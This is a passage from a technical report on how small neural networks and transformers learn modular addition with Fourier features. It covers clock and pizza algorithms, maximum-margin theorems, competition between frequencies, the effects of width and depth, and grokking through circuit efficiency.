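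½ cos w(a + b − c)

This is the clock's score. The multiplication also produces eight other waves, which all still contain a random phase. When the network sums its units, the clock scores reinforce one another at the right answer and the other waves mostly cancel.

Each unit adds a signal of 0.5 to the right answer's logit through the clock score, but its other waves add noise with a typical size of about 1, twice the signal. Across N units with independent phases, the signal grows to N/2 and the noise only to about √N. With 64 units, the signal is 32 and the noise about 8, and with 256 units, the signal is 128 and the noise about 16.

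*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* measures how accurate such hand-built networks are at p = 97. The averages below are over 40 random choices of phases.

| Width | Accuracy with squared units | Accuracy with ReLU units |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 20% | 4% |
| 32 | 62% | 13% |
| 64 | 96% | 37% |
| 128 | 99.97% | 75% |
| 256 | 100% | 98% |
| 512 | 100% | 99.99% |

The narrowest network is handicapped because its noise is large relative to its signal and its 16 units cannot cover all 48 frequencies. Once a network is wide enough to include every frequency, additional units only repeat frequencies with new phases. Gromov points out that these units add redundancy rather than new features. The redundancy improves accuracy because the noise cancels more completely.

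ReLU units need more width because only half of what they compute is useful. ReLU(x) equals ½x + ½|x|, and the ½x part never multiplies the two inputs together, so it adds only noise. He et al. confirmed this in their trained network with p = 23. The network still answered every question correctly when they replaced ReLU with the absolute value or the square after training, but accuracy fell to about 4%, roughly chance, when they replaced it with x or x³.

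Training produced solutions close to Gromov's construction, even with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The trained networks were also more accurate than hand-built ones of the same width, because training adjusted the phases so that they cancel better than random phases do.

The shape of the waves can differ. In the trained ReLU networks of *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, the input weights were close to square waves, which jump between a high and a low value. Square input waves improved the hand-built ReLU networks, from 75% to 80% at width 128, but made the networks with squared units slightly worse. This suggests training adapts the shape of the wave to the type of unit.

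### A majority vote with two false peaks

In the network of He and colleagues, both numbers pass through the same input weights, so φ₁ and φ₂ are equal. As a result, two of the eight unwanted waves no longer cancel. In Gromov's construction, these waves are

¼ cos(w(2a − c) + φ₁ − φ₂) and ¼ cos(w(2b − c) + φ₂ − φ₁)

If the two phases are equal, they cancel, and the waves add up across units as the clock scores do. One wave peaks at the answer 2a and the other at 2b, each half as strong as the peak at a + b.

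He and colleagues calculated the total for an idealised network with squared units, in which every frequency has the same number of units, all units are equally strong and the remaining noise cancels exactly. If q is the number of units per frequency and g is the strength of each unit, the logit of the answer c is

(gq/2) · (−1 + (p/2)·[c = a + b] + (p/4)·[c = 2a] + (p/4)·[c = 2b])

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true modulo p, and 0 otherwise. For 3 + 8 with p = 23, the part in the large round brackets is 10.5 for the right answer, 11. It is 4.75 for the false peaks at 6 and 16, and −1 for the other 20 answers. For 3 + 3, all three peaks fall on the right answer, which gets 22 while every other answer gets −1.

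Apart from the false peaks, this is an indicator function, which has one value for the right answer and another for every wrong answer. "Majority voting" is a loose name for the process because the units contribute scores of different sizes.

The false peaks come from the pizza's weakness on nearly opposite numbers. With squared units, a circle's score is cos²(w(a − b)/2) · cos w(a + b − c). This expands into one wave that peaks at a + b and two half-strength waves that peak at 2a and 2b. Added up across all the circles, the half-strength waves make 2a and 2b score higher than the other wrong answers, but still well below the right one.

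To test how much the variety of frequencies matters, He and colleagues built networks with 128 units of fixed strength and divided the units among different numbers of frequencies. The average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.60 with two, 0.029 with four, about 3 × 10⁻⁸ with eight and about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all 11. Since the number and strength of the units stayed the same, the improvement came from spreading them over more frequencies.

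The variety of phases matters too. Networks with all 11 frequencies but phases from only a fifth of the circle had a loss of 4.82, which is worse than the 3.14 they would have had by giving all 23 answers the same probability.

### The largest margin uses every frequency

Gromov's weights are one of many solutions. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) asks which solution has the largest margin. This question makes sense only if the size of the weights is fixed, because in a network with one hidden layer of squared units, doubling all the weights multiplies every logit, and therefore the margin, by eight without changing any prediction.

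The researchers measured a network's size with the L₂,₃ norm. A unit's length is the square root of the sum of its squared weights, and the norm is the cube root of the sum of all the units' cubed lengths. A maximum-margin solution is a network that, among all networks of the same size, has the largest margin on its worst question.

The theorem applies to networks with at least 4(p − 1) squared units, or 232 for p = 59, and covers all p² questions. In every maximum-margin solution, each active unit has a single frequency, its weights are cosine waves, and its output phase is the sum of its two input phases. Each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies appears in at least one unit.

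The proof starts with the average margin, which is the right answer's logit minus the average logit of the wrong ones. Each unit adds its own contribution to this margin. That contribution is a sum over frequencies, and each term multiplies the strengths of three waves, two in the input weights and one in the output weights. If the sum of a unit's squared weights is fixed, the unit contributes most when it uses a single frequency. Dividing the squared weights equally between two frequencies would shrink each strength by a factor of √2 and each product by a factor of 2√2, so the two products together would be 1/√2, or about 71%, of the original.

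Maximising the average margin determines the form of each unit, but not which frequencies the network should use. That choice depends on the margin over the strongest wrong answer on the worst question. This margin can equal the average margin only if all wrong answers tie on every question. At p = 59 this happened only when all 29 frequencies shared the amplitude equally, and the theorem also requires every frequency to be present.

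*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to sums of more than two numbers. For k numbers, the network raises its inputs to the power k, and the theorem requires at least 2²ᵏ⁻² · (p − 1) units, though the researchers say that fewer may be enough. Each additional number makes the required width four times as large. When the researchers trained a network with 2,944 units, the theorem's minimum, to add four numbers modulo 47, it used all 23 frequencies almost equally.

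These theorems describe the best possible solution, which training may not reach. To connect them to training, Morwani and colleagues cite an earlier result that networks minimising the loss plus a penalty on large weights approach the maximum margin as the penalty approaches zero. That result applies only to networks that reach this minimum, and gradient descent could in principle get stuck at a worse solution.

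In experiments by Morwani and colleagues, networks with squared units and a penalty based on the L₂,₃ norm approached the predicted margin and used every frequency. Nearly all the strength of each unit's input weights was in one frequency. With ReLU units and an ordinary penalty on squared weights, which the theorem does not cover, the dominant frequency accounted for about 90%.

### Why many networks keep only a few

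Some trained networks use every frequency, as the theorem predicts. The network of He and colleagues used all 11 at p = 23. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, the units' main frequencies were spread roughly evenly from 1 to 48. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that all seven frequencies were about equally common in a network with 1,024 units and p = 15.

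Other networks use far fewer frequencies. Nanda and colleagues' transformer used five of 56 possible frequencies, and Yip and colleagues' main network used four of 29. The logarithmic formula shows that a few frequencies are enough for a reasonable margin, but it doesn't explain why training stops there when more would make the margin larger. McCracken and colleagues saw the number drop when they added layers or trainable embeddings, and they write that they don't know why.

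One possible explanation is that frequencies compete during training. He et al. describe this as a lottery within each unit. A unit's random starting weights contain every frequency, and all of them begin to grow. A frequency that starts out strong, with an output phase close to twice its input phase, grows fastest and soon dominates the unit. This explains why each unit ends up with one frequency, but not why a whole network has only a few, because different frequencies should dominate different units in a wide network.

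*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) analyzes networks with two layers of weights and finds that weight decay sets the same threshold for every group of units to survive. Random differences in the groups' starting weights determine which frequencies cross it. This could leave a network with only a few frequencies, but it does not by itself explain why some architectures lose more frequencies than others.

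Frequencies may also differ in how strongly the input represents them. In an experiment in *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), the input represented the numbers from 0 to 19 through three waves with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned the frequencies from strongest to weakest. When each number has its own input slot instead, all frequencies are equally strong. A trainable embedding could make them unequal by amplifying whichever frequencies happen to start out stronger. The first few might then solve the task before the rest have grown, but this last step is a conjecture.

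The size of the weights may be another reason. The rough calculation below was made for this report and is not a published result. It groups the weights by the frequency they serve and assumes that each group's output is proportional to the size of its weights raised to the power L. For ReLU networks, L is the number of weight layers the signal passes through. L is 2 for a network with one hidden layer, and a trainable embedding or another hidden layer raises it by one.

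Weight decay penalises the sum of all squared weights, so suppose that this sum is fixed at 1. A single group that uses all of it has size 1 and output 1. If m equal groups share it, each has a squared size of 1/m and therefore a size of 1/√m. Each group's output is (1/√m)ᴸ, and their total output is

m · (1/√m)ᴸ = m^(1 − L/2)

For L = 2 the total is 1, so using more frequencies carries no penalty. For L = 3 it is 1/√m, and for L = 4 it is 1/m. The table shows the earlier margins at p = 59 multiplied by these totals. It also includes a set of five frequencies, which has a margin of 0.549 before any penalty.

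| Frequencies | Margin at L = 2 | Margin at L = 3 | Margin at L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any single one | 0.0057 | 0.0057 | 0.0057 |
| 3, 15, 17 | 0.355 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 3, 4, 8, 15, 17 | 0.549 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| All 29 | 1.017 | 0.19 | 0.035 |

A single frequency is by far the worst choice in every column. At L = 2, all 29 frequencies are clearly best. At L = 3, three frequencies do slightly better than 29, and five do better than either. At L = 4, three or five frequencies have more than three times the margin of the full set. There may be better sets of three or five, which would strengthen the case for using only a few. This pattern fits both the networks that use all frequencies, which have one hidden layer and no trainable embedding, and the drop McCracken and colleagues observed.

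The theorem of Morwani and colleagues is consistent with this calculation, although their network has L = 3 because it uses squared units. Their norm sums cubed lengths instead of squared ones. If three groups share a fixed sum of cubes equally, each produces a third of the original output, so the total stays the same. They prove more generally that combining units does not reduce the output for a given norm when the exponent in the norm matches the power at which the output grows. Their choice of norm therefore removes the penalty that ordinary weight decay would impose on combining units.

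The calculation assumes that each frequency has its own weights in every layer, that all groups are equally strong, and that the noise within each group cancels. It also assumes that training finds the largest margin for a given sum of squared weights, though in practice training may stop much earlier. With squared units (L = 3), dividing a group's weights among more units of the same frequency also reduces the margin, so the calculation applies only if each group has roughly the minimum number of units needed to cancel its noise.

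The same exponents could produce a survival threshold like the one in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*. When a group's output is proportional to the size of its weights to the power L, the loss enlarges the group with a force proportional to its size to the power L − 1, while weight decay shrinks it with a force proportional to its size. At L = 2 both forces fall at the same rate as the group gets smaller, so starting small is no particular disadvantage. At L = 3, halving the group's size reduces the growth force to a quarter but the decay force only to a half. Below a certain size the decay force is stronger, and the group disappears.

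The weight calculation above cannot fully explain why networks use several frequencies, because it leaves out the learning rule, which also affects how many they use. *Grokking Can Be Steered* compares networks trained with two learning rules at p = 31, where there are 15 possible frequencies. Networks trained with Adam, a common form of gradient descent, needed their strongest 6.7 frequencies on average to recover 95% of their accuracy, while those trained with an alternative rule called DFC needed 9.3.

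An experiment could test whether weight decay, rather than something else, causes a network to drop frequencies. A researcher could train a ReLU network with one hidden layer and a trainable embedding, for which L = 3, and replace ordinary weight decay with a penalty on the sum of the cubed sizes of the frequency groups. Using more frequencies would then not increase the penalty. If the network kept most of its frequencies under this penalty but only a few under ordinary weight decay, weight decay would be a likely cause of the drop. If it kept only a few in both cases, competition early in training would be the more likely explanation.

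## What changes when a network is made wider or deeper

Researchers can make a network larger by giving each input number a longer embedding, adding units to a hidden layer, or adding layers. In modular addition, these changes differ in how they affect the number of frequencies a network uses and what it does with each one. "Width" can refer to the embedding, the hidden layer or, in a transformer, both.

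Most of the evidence comes from three sets of experiments. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo et al., 2024) tracked the strength of each frequency during training. Zhong et al. and McCracken et al. varied the size of their networks.

| Researchers | What they enlarged | Range | What they kept fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Length of the embeddings | 16 to 128 numbers | Two hidden layers of 100 units |
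| Zhong and colleagues | Embeddings and hidden layer together | 32 to 512 numbers, 128 to 2,048 units | One transformer layer |
| McCracken and colleagues | Hidden layer | 512 to 16,384 units | Embeddings of 128 numbers |
| Zhong and colleagues | Number of transformer layers | 1 to 4 | Embeddings of 128 numbers in the deeper networks |
| McCracken and colleagues | Number of hidden layers | 1 to 4 | 1,024 units per layer |

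### How frequencies win and lose

The standard network of Ding and colleagues adds two numbers modulo 59. It looks up an embedding of 128 trainable numbers for each input, joins the two embeddings and passes them through its hidden layers. The embeddings start out random, so they contain all 29 frequencies at similar strengths. After 30,000 training steps, usually only three to five frequencies remained as clear circles, and the others had shrunk almost to zero.

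The researchers compare the frequencies to species competing in an ecosystem. To find out which ones survive, they trained 50 networks from each of ten random embeddings, changing the other starting weights and the choice of training questions every time. Frequencies that were stronger in the starting embedding survived more often, with a correlation of 0.85. The researchers then changed the strength of a single frequency before training. It survived in nearly every run when they made it much stronger than the rest, but rarely when they made it much weaker. This second experiment shows that starting strength affects survival and isn't just correlated with it.

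Frequencies that grew quickly in the first few steps also survived more often. A simple classifier using starting strength and early growth separated the frequencies that survived from those that died with 83.8% accuracy. But if four of 29 frequencies survive, a classifier that predicts that every frequency dies is right 86% of the time, so 83.8% is weak evidence that these two features predict survival unless the sample contained a larger share of survivors.

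He and colleagues backed their lottery account of single units with a proof. It follows three quantities for each frequency: its strength α in the unit's input weights, its strength β in the output weights, and the misalignment D, which is the gap between the output phase and twice the input phase. While all the weights are still small, training changes the strengths at these rates:

growth of α = 2p · α · β · cos D

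growth of β = p · α² · cos D

Neither formula contains the strength of any other frequency, so at this stage the frequencies in a unit grow without affecting one another. Growth is fastest at D = 0, where cos D is 1. Training also moves D towards zero, and does so faster when the strengths are larger. A well-aligned frequency therefore grows sooner, which improves its alignment further.

A small lead grows quickly under these formulas. Suppose two frequencies are perfectly aligned and α is √2 times β for both, a ratio that training preserves. β then grows at a rate of 2p · β², so 1/β falls at the same constant rate for both frequencies. If β starts at 0.010 for one frequency and 0.008 for the other, 1/β starts at 100 and 125. When the first value has fallen to 10, the second has fallen to 35, so β is now 0.1 for the first frequency and about 0.029 for the second. The first frequency started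 1.25 times as strong as the second and is now 3.5 times as strong.

If all frequencies start with equal strength, the one with the smallest misalignment dominates with high probability, according to the theorem. The proof assumes squared units, very small starting weights, infinitely small training steps, no weight decay and a training set that contains every question. He and colleagues saw similar competition between frequencies in an experiment with ReLU units, weight decay and only 75% of the questions. Each unit had a leading frequency by the time the network had memorised its training questions, and weight decay then removed what was left of the others.

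The number of frequencies that win in at least one unit depends on how many units the network has. If each of the 11 frequencies at p = 23 is equally likely to win in each unit, a network with M units should lack 11 · (10/11)ᴹ frequencies on average, which is 1.6 with 20 units and less than 0.001 with 100. In a network of this kind, widening the hidden layer adds frequencies until all are present, and after that it only adds more units for each.

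The network of Ding and colleagues differs because all its units read the same trainable embeddings. A frequency that fades from the embeddings fades for every unit at once, which may be why selection affects the whole network. The frequencies also seem to influence one another, with some pairs speeding up each other's growth and others slowing it. The researchers described the first 1,000 steps well with linear equations in which the growth of each frequency depends on the strengths of the others. The full equations have 870 adjustable coefficients for 29 frequencies, so a good fit is not surprising, but a version with most of the coefficients set to zero fitted almost as well.

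### Longer embeddings keep more circles

When Ding and colleagues lengthened the embeddings from 16 numbers to 128, the average number of surviving circles rose. They treat embedding length as the resource the frequencies compete for, so longer embeddings support more frequencies. They suggest that the extra circles may make the network more robust, but less efficient in its use of weights and harder to interpret.

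Lack of space is probably not the whole explanation. A circle needs two dimensions, so an embedding of 16 numbers has room for eight separate circles, but the networks usually kept fewer than eight even when the embedding had 128 numbers.

A longer embedding also makes the starting strengths of the frequencies more equal. Ding and colleagues drew the initial embedding values from a normal distribution. For embeddings of length d, the standard deviation of the starting strengths is therefore 1/√d of their average, or 25% at d = 16 and 9% at d = 128. The leading frequencies have a smaller head start in longer embeddings, so more frequencies may become established before the rest fade. A researcher could test this by giving all frequencies the same starting strength at d = 16. If as many frequencies then survived as at d = 128, the head start would be the better explanation.

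In another experiment, Ding and colleagues froze the random embeddings and trained only the rest of the network. To read a perfect circle from frozen embeddings, a layer needs one weighted sum that gives the right cosine for all 59 numbers and another that gives the right sine. These requirements form 118 equations with 2d adjustable weights, where d is the length of each embedding. For random embeddings, the equations have a solution when d is at least 59. The loss on unseen questions was much lower above d = 59 than below it. After 10,000 steps it was highest between about 20 and 59, and the researchers can only speculate about why. At d = 128, the network could therefore read any of the 29 circles from its embeddings before training had changed them. Most of the circles still disappeared when the embeddings were trainable, so they disappeared because of the inductive bias of training,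 not a lack of capacity.

### Can one circle be enough?

Ding and colleagues removed circles from a trained network to see how many it needed. The network could not do the task with one circle left, still had considerable loss with two, and had close to zero loss with three. But McCracken and colleagues found a few trained networks that used only one frequency.

These results are compatible, because a circle trained alongside others is much weaker than one trained alone. Suppose a network adds three equal clocks at p = 59, with frequencies 3, 15 and 17 and a total amplitude of 40. The right answer's logit is about 14 above the next highest, and the loss is below 0.0001. If a researcher removes two of the clocks, the third still ranks the right answer first on every question, but its amplitude is only 13.3, and the margin falls to 0.08. The right answer's probability is then just 15%, for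 a loss of 1.87. With real weights, a little noise would also make many predictions wrong.

A single clock can compensate with a much larger amplitude. The one-frequency networks of McCracken and colleagues had an average margin of 2.82. At p = 59, a clean clock needs an amplitude of about 500 to reach that margin, while the three clocks in the example need a total amplitude of about 8. Weight decay penalises the large weights that an amplitude of 500 requires. Even at a margin of 2.82, the loss would be about 0.11, so training would still push the network to improve. This is consistent with one-frequency networks being rare.

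Ding and colleagues also tried to make networks learn with fewer circles from the start. They first trained a network normally to see which circles became strongest. Then they went back to its starting embedding, erased most of the frequencies and trained again:

- With only the strongest frequency left, other frequencies grew back, and the network finished with four circles.
- With the two strongest left, the network used just those two and reached a loss of about 10⁻⁷.
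- With one or two frequencies chosen at random, the network finished with at least three circles.

The second result shows that two circles can be enough. The researchers suspect that ordinary training tends to produce redundant circles, and they attribute the failure of random pairs to the starting embedding, which favours some frequencies over others. The spacing between the two frequencies may also matter. With a total amplitude of 1 and p = 59, clocks at frequencies 1 and 2 give a margin of 0.014, while clocks at 1 and 8 give 0.158. A random pair may therefore be a poor choice, whereas training had already selected the two strongest frequencies.

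None of the runs ended with a single circle. However, they all used networks with two hidden layers, while the one-frequency networks of McCracken and colleagues had only one hidden layer. The experiments show that training does not produce the one-circle solution under common settings, but not that the solution is impossible.

### Wider transformers need more attention to become clocks

Zhong and colleagues found that width affected how their transformers combined two inputs. They introduced a setting called the attention rate, which ranges from 0 for constant attention to 1 for ordinary attention, with a mix of the two in between. Constant attention gives both inputs a weight of 1. If ordinary attention would give them weights of 0.8 and 0.2, an attention rate of 0.5 gives them the halfway values of 0.9 and 0.6.

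"The Clock and the Pizza" used two measurements to sort hundreds of networks automatically. The first is how similarly the output responds to small changes in each input, which is close to 1 in a pizza. The second, distance irrelevance, measures how little the right answer's logit depends on a − b. It divides the spread of this logit among questions with the same a − b by its spread among all questions. A value near 0 means that a − b largely determines the logit, as in a pizza, and a value near 1 means that a − b hardly matters, as in a clock. The paper's main example of a pizza scored 0.17, and its main example of a clock scored 0.85.

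*The Clock and the Pizza* reports an experiment that trained one-layer transformers on modular addition, with widths between 32 and 512 and attention rates between 0 and 1. The pizza algorithm dominated at low attention rates and the clock algorithm at high ones, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed a higher attention rate before the clock algorithm became dominant.

Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the balance between attention and the linear layers, which multiply their inputs by weights and add the results. As a network widens, its linear layers handle longer lists of numbers, while attention still contributes only single numbers as multipliers. The linear layers, which the pizza relies on, therefore become more capable relative to attention, which the clock relies on.

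This is a conjecture, because the experiments locate the boundary without isolating its cause. Widening the network lengthened the embeddings, added ReLU units and enlarged the attention heads (the parts that each compute one set of attention weights), while the number of heads stayed at four. A more direct test would widen only the hidden layer, or add heads as the network grows. If the balance between attention and linear layers explains the boundary, extra heads should move it back towards lower attention rates.

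Another possible explanation is that wider networks reach a very low loss while they still resemble pizzas, and further training then changes them little. In one network with ordinary attention, Zhong and colleagues saw a pizza-like pattern early in training that gradually disappeared. They trained all their networks for the same number of passes through the data, so training the wide ones for longer would help to decide between the two explanations.

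The researchers also went beyond the original range and, at width 1,024 with ordinary attention, obtained a network that met their definition of a pizza. Its distance irrelevance was 0.156. This took several tries, so it shows that such networks exist at that width but not that they are typical.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that the clock does not occur in practice, so they would describe the boundary differently. They dispute the name of the method and the account of the computation's first steps, but the measured change in the logits holds whether or not they are right. The wider networks needed more attention before they scored answers equally well for all distances between a and b.

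### Wider hidden layers have cleaner units

McCracken and colleagues widened only the hidden layer. For each of three architectures (pizza transformers, clock transformers and networks without attention), they trained 500 networks at each of four widths, from 512 to 16,384 units. In narrower networks, some units combined a main wave with a weaker wave at a second frequency. This became less common as the layer got wider, and a single wave described each unit's input better.

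ReLU itself produces some of these extra waves. He et al. showed that a training step on a ReLU unit also pushes its weights towards multiples of the main frequency. This push weakens roughly with the square of the multiple, so at three times the main frequency it is about a ninth as strong. Because they analyzed each unit separately, their result does not explain why the extra waves fade in wide layers.

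One possible reason is that a wide layer has more units for each frequency. If a network uses five frequencies, a layer of 512 units has about 100 for each, and a layer of 16,384 has more than 3,000. Adding up that many phases can cancel the noise of individual units without a second wave. Extra width would then make each circle more precise, but the network would still add several circles to get its answer.

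The trend towards simple units had exceptions. In very wide layers, a few units traced waves with half-integer frequencies, such as 3.5. Earlier theoretical models allow only whole-number frequencies.

### Depth and trainable embeddings leave fewer frequencies

Adding layers affects the number of frequencies a network learns much more than adding width does. McCracken and colleagues trained networks without attention for every modulus p from 59 to 66. With one hidden layer and a separate input slot for each number, the networks learned about p/2 frequencies, which is nearly all that exist. With a second hidden layer, they learned only a handful. Putting a trainable embedding in front of a single hidden layer had the same effect.

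The embedding result is especially informative because the embedding adds no capacity here. It multiplies the input by one table of weights, and the next layer multiplies the result by another, so a single table can always replace the two. Conversely, an embedding of 128 numbers is long enough to reproduce any first layer that a network without an embedding could have at these moduli. Both networks can therefore represent exactly the same functions, including the one that uses every frequency, but training leads them to different solutions.

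Weight decay may cause this drop, which McCracken and colleagues could not explain. The earlier margin calculation suggests that weight decay favours fewer frequencies once a signal passes through three or more layers of weights. A trainable embedding counts as one of these layers, even though it adds no capacity.

Ding and colleagues provide some evidence that weight decay removes frequencies from deep networks. Their network has four layers of weights, counting the embedding. When they trained it without weight decay, all the frequencies remained, and as they increased weight decay, the number of circles fell. However, the network without weight decay failed on unseen questions, and the frequencies in its embeddings may partly have been left over from its random starting values. A stronger test would compare networks that all generalise, with and without the extra layer, at several levels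 of weight decay.

Zhong and colleagues found that deeper transformers were less likely to have embeddings that formed clean circles. The share fell from 34.31% with one layer to 9.95% with two, then was 11.55% with three and 6.08% with four. The comparison does not isolate the effect of depth, because the one-layer networks had many different widths, while the deeper ones all had a width of 128.

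A network can fail the test for clean circles and still use waves. The test took the four directions along which the embeddings varied most and measured how closely each matched a single wave. The average match had to be at least 99.5%, so even if three directions match perfectly, the network fails when more than 2% of the fourth's variation comes from other frequencies. A network can fail even if its embeddings consist entirely of clean circles. When two circles are about equally strong, the method cannot reliably separate them and may return directions that mix the two, and an even mix of two waves scores only 50%.

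The drop in circular embeddings is therefore weak evidence that deeper transformers use a different algorithm. The drop also fits the later finding by McCracken and colleagues that the odd curves in such plots come from ordinary waves of different frequencies. Ding and colleagues counted frequencies directly, which avoids having to infer the algorithm from the shape of a plot.

Depth had the opposite effect in another experiment. Zhong and colleagues trained networks without attention that added the two embeddings and passed the sum through one or two ReLU layers. The two-layer networks tended to have more circular embeddings and logits more like those of the pizza algorithm. Concatenating the embeddings instead of adding them also changed the results sharply, even with the same number of layers. The effect of depth on the embeddings therefore depends on how the network combines its inputs.

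A network does not necessarily use an added layer for an extra step of computation. Zhong and colleagues removed the second ReLU from one of the two-layer pizza networks, letting negative values pass through unchanged. The network still answered every question correctly, and its loss fell slightly, from 6.20 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.89 × 10⁻⁷. The second layer had in effect only multiplied its input by weights, much as an embedding does. If this is common, deeper networks may learn different solutions mainly because the extra weights change how training proceeds, rather than because the networks compute more steps.

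### From small networks to large ones

Larger networks did not typically replace their sum of circles with a single precise one in any of these experiments. Longer embeddings led to more circles, and wider hidden layers had cleaner units. Wider transformers used the pizza algorithm at attention rates where narrower ones used the clock algorithm, although a single pizza is less reliable than a single clock. Added depth came closest to producing a simpler solution, reducing the number of frequencies from about 30 to a handful, but the networks still combined them.

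These trends describe how size affects which working solution a network learns. The small networks already solved the task, so the experiments cannot show whether a larger network would find an exact rule that a smaller one cannot represent or learn. The experiments also used the same learning rate and weight decay at every width, which can affect wide and narrow networks differently. Some of the differences may therefore come from these settings rather than from size.

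The networks are also tiny compared with language models. The standard network of Ding and colleagues has about 49,000 weights. The widest one without attention in the study by McCracken and colleagues has about five million, less than a thousandth as many as Llama-3.1-8B. But the networks are large for their task. There are only 3,481 possible questions at p = 59, fewer than the units in the widest hidden layers, and training sets often contained 80% or 90% of the questions.

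A language model learns from text that covers only a small part of what people may ask, and its weights serve many tasks. A larger model might use its extra weights for another way of adding numbers or for something unrelated to arithmetic. The modular-addition networks have only one task, so researchers cannot use their results to predict how a language model would divide its weights. For modular addition, researchers also know every possible frequency in advance and can count how many a network uses, but they have no such list of candidate procedures for most of what a language model does.

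## What counts as the simplest solution

Networks trained to add numbers usually do so on several circles, though a network that uses one circle seems simpler than one that uses five. This is evidence against a bias towards simplicity only by some measures, because by others the five-circle network is simpler.

### Five measures

With unlimited precision, a single clock and a set of five clocks at frequencies 3, 4, 8, 15 and 17 are both exact algorithms for p = 59.

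| Measure | Simpler solution |
|---|---|
| Length of the shortest program | One frequency, by a few bits |
| Number of distinct parts | One frequency |
| Size of the weights for a given margin | Five frequencies |
| Volume of the weight region with the same behaviour | Unknown |
| Number of sequential steps | Tie |

**Program length.** The two networks give the same answers, so the same shortest program reproduces both. It adds the numbers and subtracts p if necessary. Program length distinguishes the networks only if the program must also follow each network's method. A program for the single clock can use k = 1. A program for the five clocks has to specify which five of the 29 frequencies to use. There are 118,755 such sets, so this takes about 17 bits, or roughly two characters of text. A program that uses all 29 frequencies needs no list, so it is shorter than the one that uses five.

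The comparison is closer if the program also has to store the weights. The single clock's margin is about 97 times smaller, so each of its weights needs about 6.6 more bits of precision, but it has only a fifth as many circles to store. If the five-clock network needs b bits per weight, the ratio of the single clock's total to the five-clock network's is b + 6.6 to 5b, so the single clock is shorter if b is more than about 1.65.

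A solution with one circle has fewer distinct parts than one with five, so it is simpler by that measure. The ranking is less certain when counting units, because a single circle has to separate the answers alone and may need more units to cancel its noise than each of the five does.

**Weight size.** The earlier margin calculation also gives how large the weights must be to reach a given margin. When the signal passes through two layers of weights, a network using one frequency needs a sum of squared weights about 97 times as large as a network using five. The ratio is about 12 with three layers and 4.4 with four. The maximum-margin theorem, which uses a different norm, requires every frequency.

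One way to measure a solution's simplicity is by its **volume**, meaning how much the weights can vary while the solution still works. Singular learning theory makes this measure precise, but it doesn't determine whether the exact algorithm or a combination of approximate ones is simpler.

Simplicity can be measured by the number of sequential steps a solution needs. By this measure, a solution with five circles is as simple as a solution with one, because the circles work in parallel and need no extra layers. The measure matters more for tasks that people solve step by step, where shallow networks sometimes find shortcuts.

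### The case for short programs

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed an ideal method for learning from data. It considers every program that could have produced the data and halves a program's weight for each additional bit of length. No computer can carry this out in full, but some researchers suspect that training a neural network does something similar, finding short programs without searching through them one by one.

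The main evidence is that networks generalise even when they have enough capacity to memorise. A network that learns real image labels well can also memorise random labels for the same images. A network trained on modular addition often memorises its training questions first and starts answering unseen questions correctly much later, an effect called grokking. By then it has replaced a long table of answers with a method that can be written in a few lines.

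Neural networks tend to compute simple functions even before training. For example, a unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that outputs "yes" if the weighted sum of its inputs plus an offset is positive can compute 14 different yes-or-no functions. Two of them give the same output whatever the inputs are. If all 14 functions were equally likely, these two would together come up 14% of the time. If the two weights and the offset are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, they come up 55% of the time. Many different settings of the weights give the same constant output, because a large offset outweighs the inputs.

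Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chris Mingard and their colleagues found that random weights in larger networks produce simple functions far more often than complex ones. A function is simple in this sense if its outputs can be compressed into a short description. They also found that training tends to reach the functions that random weights are likely to produce.

These arguments explain why a network might learn modular addition rather than a table of memorised answers, but not which method it uses to add. Every network that answers all p² questions correctly computes the same function from questions to answers, whether it uses one circle or 29. A simple function can also have a redundant implementation. For example, averaging the outputs of ten identical copies of a network gives the same answers as one copy, so nine of the copies are redundant.

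Even a learner that followed Solomonoff's rule would have little reason to prefer one circle. Having to list its frequencies would divide the weight of each set of five by about 2¹⁷, but there are also about 2¹⁷ such sets, so together they get about as much weight as one program that needs no list.

### Circuit efficiency

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains grokking in terms of weight size rather than program length. A circuit is efficient in this sense if it produces large logits with a small weight norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights.

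Once a network answers all its training questions correctly, it can still reduce its loss by scaling up its logits, which makes it more confident. This usually requires larger weights, which weight decay penalises. A circuit that produces larger logits from the same weight norm therefore has an advantage, even if another circuit fits the training data equally well.

A memorising circuit has to store something for each new training question, so it should become less efficient as the training set grows. A circuit that adds should stay as efficient as before, because it already answers every new question correctly. The two circuits are equally efficient at some critical number of training questions. Weight decay favours addition when the training set is larger than that and memorisation when it is smaller.

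Varma and colleagues tested this with one-layer transformers and p = 113. They produced networks that only memorised by giving the training questions random answers. They produced networks that only added by training on large sets of questions, and checked that the cosine scores of the clock formula made up at least 95% of the size of the logits. The memorising networks needed a larger norm to reach a given logit when they had more questions to store, while the adding networks did not.

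The theory also predicts that a network can unlearn addition. The researchers trained networks on all the questions until they could add, then continued training them on only a subset. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other questions fell to nearly zero. As predicted, the drop occurred at about the same subset size for every strength of weight decay, because weight decay penalizes large weights in both circuits.

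Near the critical training set size, the two circuits can coexist. Of 200 networks trained on 1,500 to 2,050 of the 12,769 questions, at least six ended with a clear mixture of the two. One of these answered 83% of the unseen questions correctly.

A theorem in the paper describes when weight decay keeps one circuit and when it keeps several. Suppose multiplying a circuit's weights by c multiplies its output by c^κ. For a ReLU network without offsets, κ is the number of weight layers, called L in the earlier margin calculation. Let P be the norm a circuit needs to produce an output of standard size. To produce w times that output, it needs a norm of w^(1/κ) · P, and ordinary weight decay penalizes the square of this norm.

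- If κ is below 2, every circuit keeps some strength, and more efficient circuits keep more. With κ = 1.2, a circuit that needs half the norm of another ends up eight times as strong.
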